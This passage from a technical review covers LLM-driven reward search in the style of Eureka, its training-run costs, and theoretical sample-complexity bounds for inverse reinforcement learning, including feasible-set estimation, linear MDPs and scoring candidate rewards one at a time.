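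*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that Eureka-style methods use full training runs as their inner loop. Early IRL had the same structure, but these methods use a language model as the outer loop. Five searches, each with five rounds of 16 rewards, require 400 training runs per task, compared with Abbeel and Ng's 30 per driving style. At a million steps per run, that is 400 million steps, or more than a year of continuous movement for a real robot that makes ten decisions a second. Ma and colleagues could do this many runs because their simulator ran on graphics processors, which sped up training by up to a thousand times. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* avoids the training runs by having a language model revise the robot's control program after every trial, but its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

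Later work tries to make the search more efficient. *RF-Agent* (2026) reports that earlier methods brought only limited improvement on complex control tasks. It arranges the candidate rewards in a tree so that the language model can use what it learned from other branches. According to *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), writing one reward for a whole task makes the code complicated and often requires human feedback or a long search. The paper's method splits the task into short stages and rewards each one separately.

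A better search doesn't help if the fitness function is wrong. On the humanoid tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a stronger optimiser would probably find more robots that score highly by flailing.

### What people still have to supply

Eureka needs the fitness function, a description of the task and a simulator whose variables the language model can read. The fitness function is a reward function, but it can be much cruder than one a robot could learn from. For the 20 two-handed tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests, it only recorded whether the robot had succeeded. People had to define success, and the language model generated the rewards for progress towards it.

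This division of labour works well for rotating a cup by 180 degrees. It helps much less with merging onto a motorway, where a fitness function has to weigh collisions, delay and comfort against each other. The driving researchers in Knox and colleagues' review got those weights wrong. Eureka can also accept written comments from a person who watches the policies, but that person has to notice what is missing each time. Demonstrations are a better source of rewards when people can do a task well but can't state the trade-offs.

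Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In Xu and colleagues' box-opening task, a handful of demonstrations replaced much of the search among written rewards.

### How many samples IRL needs in principle

The costs so far belong to particular algorithms. A separate line of theory asks how much data *any* IRL algorithm needs, and most of it takes the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that explain the expert, as the thing to estimate. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count an estimate as accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most $\epsilon$ anywhere, and the other way round. They let the observer query the dynamics and the expert in any state. Even so, in the worst case the number of samples must be at least on the order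 of

$$\frac{T^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\left(|S|+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

to succeed with probability $1-\delta$. Sampling every state and action equally often is enough to match this bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

Metelli and colleagues also found that some common restrictions on the reward make the problem unstable. Suppose the expert's action leads to state A 51 per cent of the time and to state B otherwise, while the alternative action leads to each half the time. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert must like A at least as much as B. An observer who estimates the 51 per cent as 49 would conclude the opposite. If the reward may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's action is enough to offset the error. Restricting the reward to the state can therefore magnify small errors in the estimated dynamics, even though AIRL's reward transferred best under that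 restriction.

An observer usually can't query any state it likes. Lindner and colleagues, in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gave an algorithm that must reach states by acting and uses its remaining uncertainty to choose where to explore. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, object that the accuracy measure in that work can give a perfect score when the estimated set of rewards is far from the true one. They use a stricter measure and also cover the case where the observer has only recorded data.

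The algorithm estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy from the records, then lowers the reward of any state-action pair that rarely appears in them. This makes the learned reward unlikely to overstate the value of unfamiliar behaviour and lead a planner to choose it. Reinforcement learning from recorded data uses the same precaution and needs a similar number of samples.

Zhao and colleagues are referring to this similarity when they call IRL "no harder than standard RL". The comparison leaves out a factor that measures how many different rewards the algorithm must estimate at once. In the worst case, this factor is about as large as the number of states. Results in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) show its effect. The learner needs on the order of $T^3|S||A|\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ trial runs to check whether one given reward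 fits the expert. It needs the larger number in Metelli and colleagues' formula to be able to check any reward. On a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, ten steps, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, these numbers are about 30 million and 280 million runs, ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm returns the feasible set with all its ambiguity, so "no harder" also doesn't mean that it finds the expert's own reward. If the records contain only the expert's trajectories, the guarantee covers only how the rewards score the expert's behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) adds that lowering rewards entry by entry does not recover the intended set exactly. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), an observer can at best use recorded data to learn one set that lies inside the feasible set and another that contains it.

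### Where large state spaces break the guarantee

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for a robot with continuous joint angles. In reinforcement learning, theorists often avoid this problem by assuming a *linear MDP*, in which $d$ known features determine both the dynamics and the reward. The number of samples needed then depends on $d$ instead of the number of states.

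Lazzati and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, any algorithm that estimates the feasible set accurately needs a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states. This holds even if the algorithm can ask a perfectly consistent expert about any state. For the merging car, the bound is on the order of 3.2 million answers. The algorithm needs these samples to learn the expert's policy. If the observer already knew the policy, the number of trial runs would depend only on $d$, $T$ and the required accuracy.

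Their way out is to stop estimating the whole set and test candidate rewards one at a time. They score a reward $r$ by how far the expert falls short of the best possible total under it:

$$\bar C(r)=J^*(r)-J(\pi_E,r)$$

Suppose someone always chooses a muffin over cake or soup, and the true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake scores 0.01, which is nearly perfect, although the feasible set excludes it. A candidate that gives 1 to the soup and −1 to the muffin and the cake scores 2. The score is still limited by what demonstrations can show. A candidate with 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and −1 for the cake also scores 0.01, because the person's choices don't show how the cake compares with the soup.

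In a linear MDP, the number of demonstrations needed for this test grows with the number of features, not the number of states, as in Abbeel and Ng's original bound. Lazzati and colleagues ran no experiments, and they consider the linear assumption too strong for many real applications. Someone must also propose the rewards to test. The program explores only once, but it must still use that data to solve a forward problem for every candidate reward $r$, because $J^*(r)$ is the value of the best policy for $r$.
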